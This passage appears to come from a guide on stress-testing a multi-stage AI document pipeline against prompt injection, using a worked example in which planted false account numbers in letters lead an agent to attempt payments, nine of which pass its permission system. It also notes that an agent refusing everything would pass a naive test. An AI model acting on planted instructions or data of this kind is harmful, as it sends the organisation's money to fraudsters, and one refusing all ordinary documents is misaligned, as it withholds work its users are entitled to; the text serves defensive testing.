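The tester should also require the pipeline to handle a minimum number of clean documents correctly, for example at least 95 of the 100, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would pass.

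If no attack of one kind succeeds across the 100 documents, the 3% upper limit on the success rate applies only to similar attacks. Someone who knows the defences should therefore also get a fixed number of attempts to beat them, and see the results after each attempt.

Suppose the open commands and false approvals cause no unauthorised actions, but the false account numbers do. The extractor records 96 of the 100, and 93 reach the digest. The agent tries to pay 40 of them, and the permission system stops 31 of those payments. Nine go through:

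96/100 × 93/96 × 40/93 × 9/40 = 9%

The pipeline fails even though the extractor and summariser were mostly accurate, so a more capable model at either stage might not help. The association can instead keep account numbers in its own register of contractors and have software take each one from there. A member of staff then has to confirm any change of account requested in a letter by calling a phone number already on file.

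Later changes don't always require a complete retest, provided that the tester has stored each stage's output.

| What changed | What to rerun | What to reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor, its prompt or the file conversion | All three stages | The test documents |
| Summariser or its prompt | Summariser and agent | Stored extractor records |
| Agent or its prompt | Agent | Stored digests, plus digests with text planted directly in them |
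| How the harness passes on messages | Every stage from the first one affected | Outputs from before that stage |
| Permission system | Policy writing and agent | Staff messages and stored digests |

The tester needs the planted digests because the summariser may have removed every open command, leaving a new agent with nothing to resist. Two possible models at each of the three stages give eight combinations, and the tester should run every one that could go into service, including those with an older model that the provider may substitute.

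After moving account numbers to the register, the association reruns the agent with all 93 digests that contained a false account. It also checks that genuine account changes still reach a member of staff. The extractor may still record the fraudster's number, but no payment uses it.
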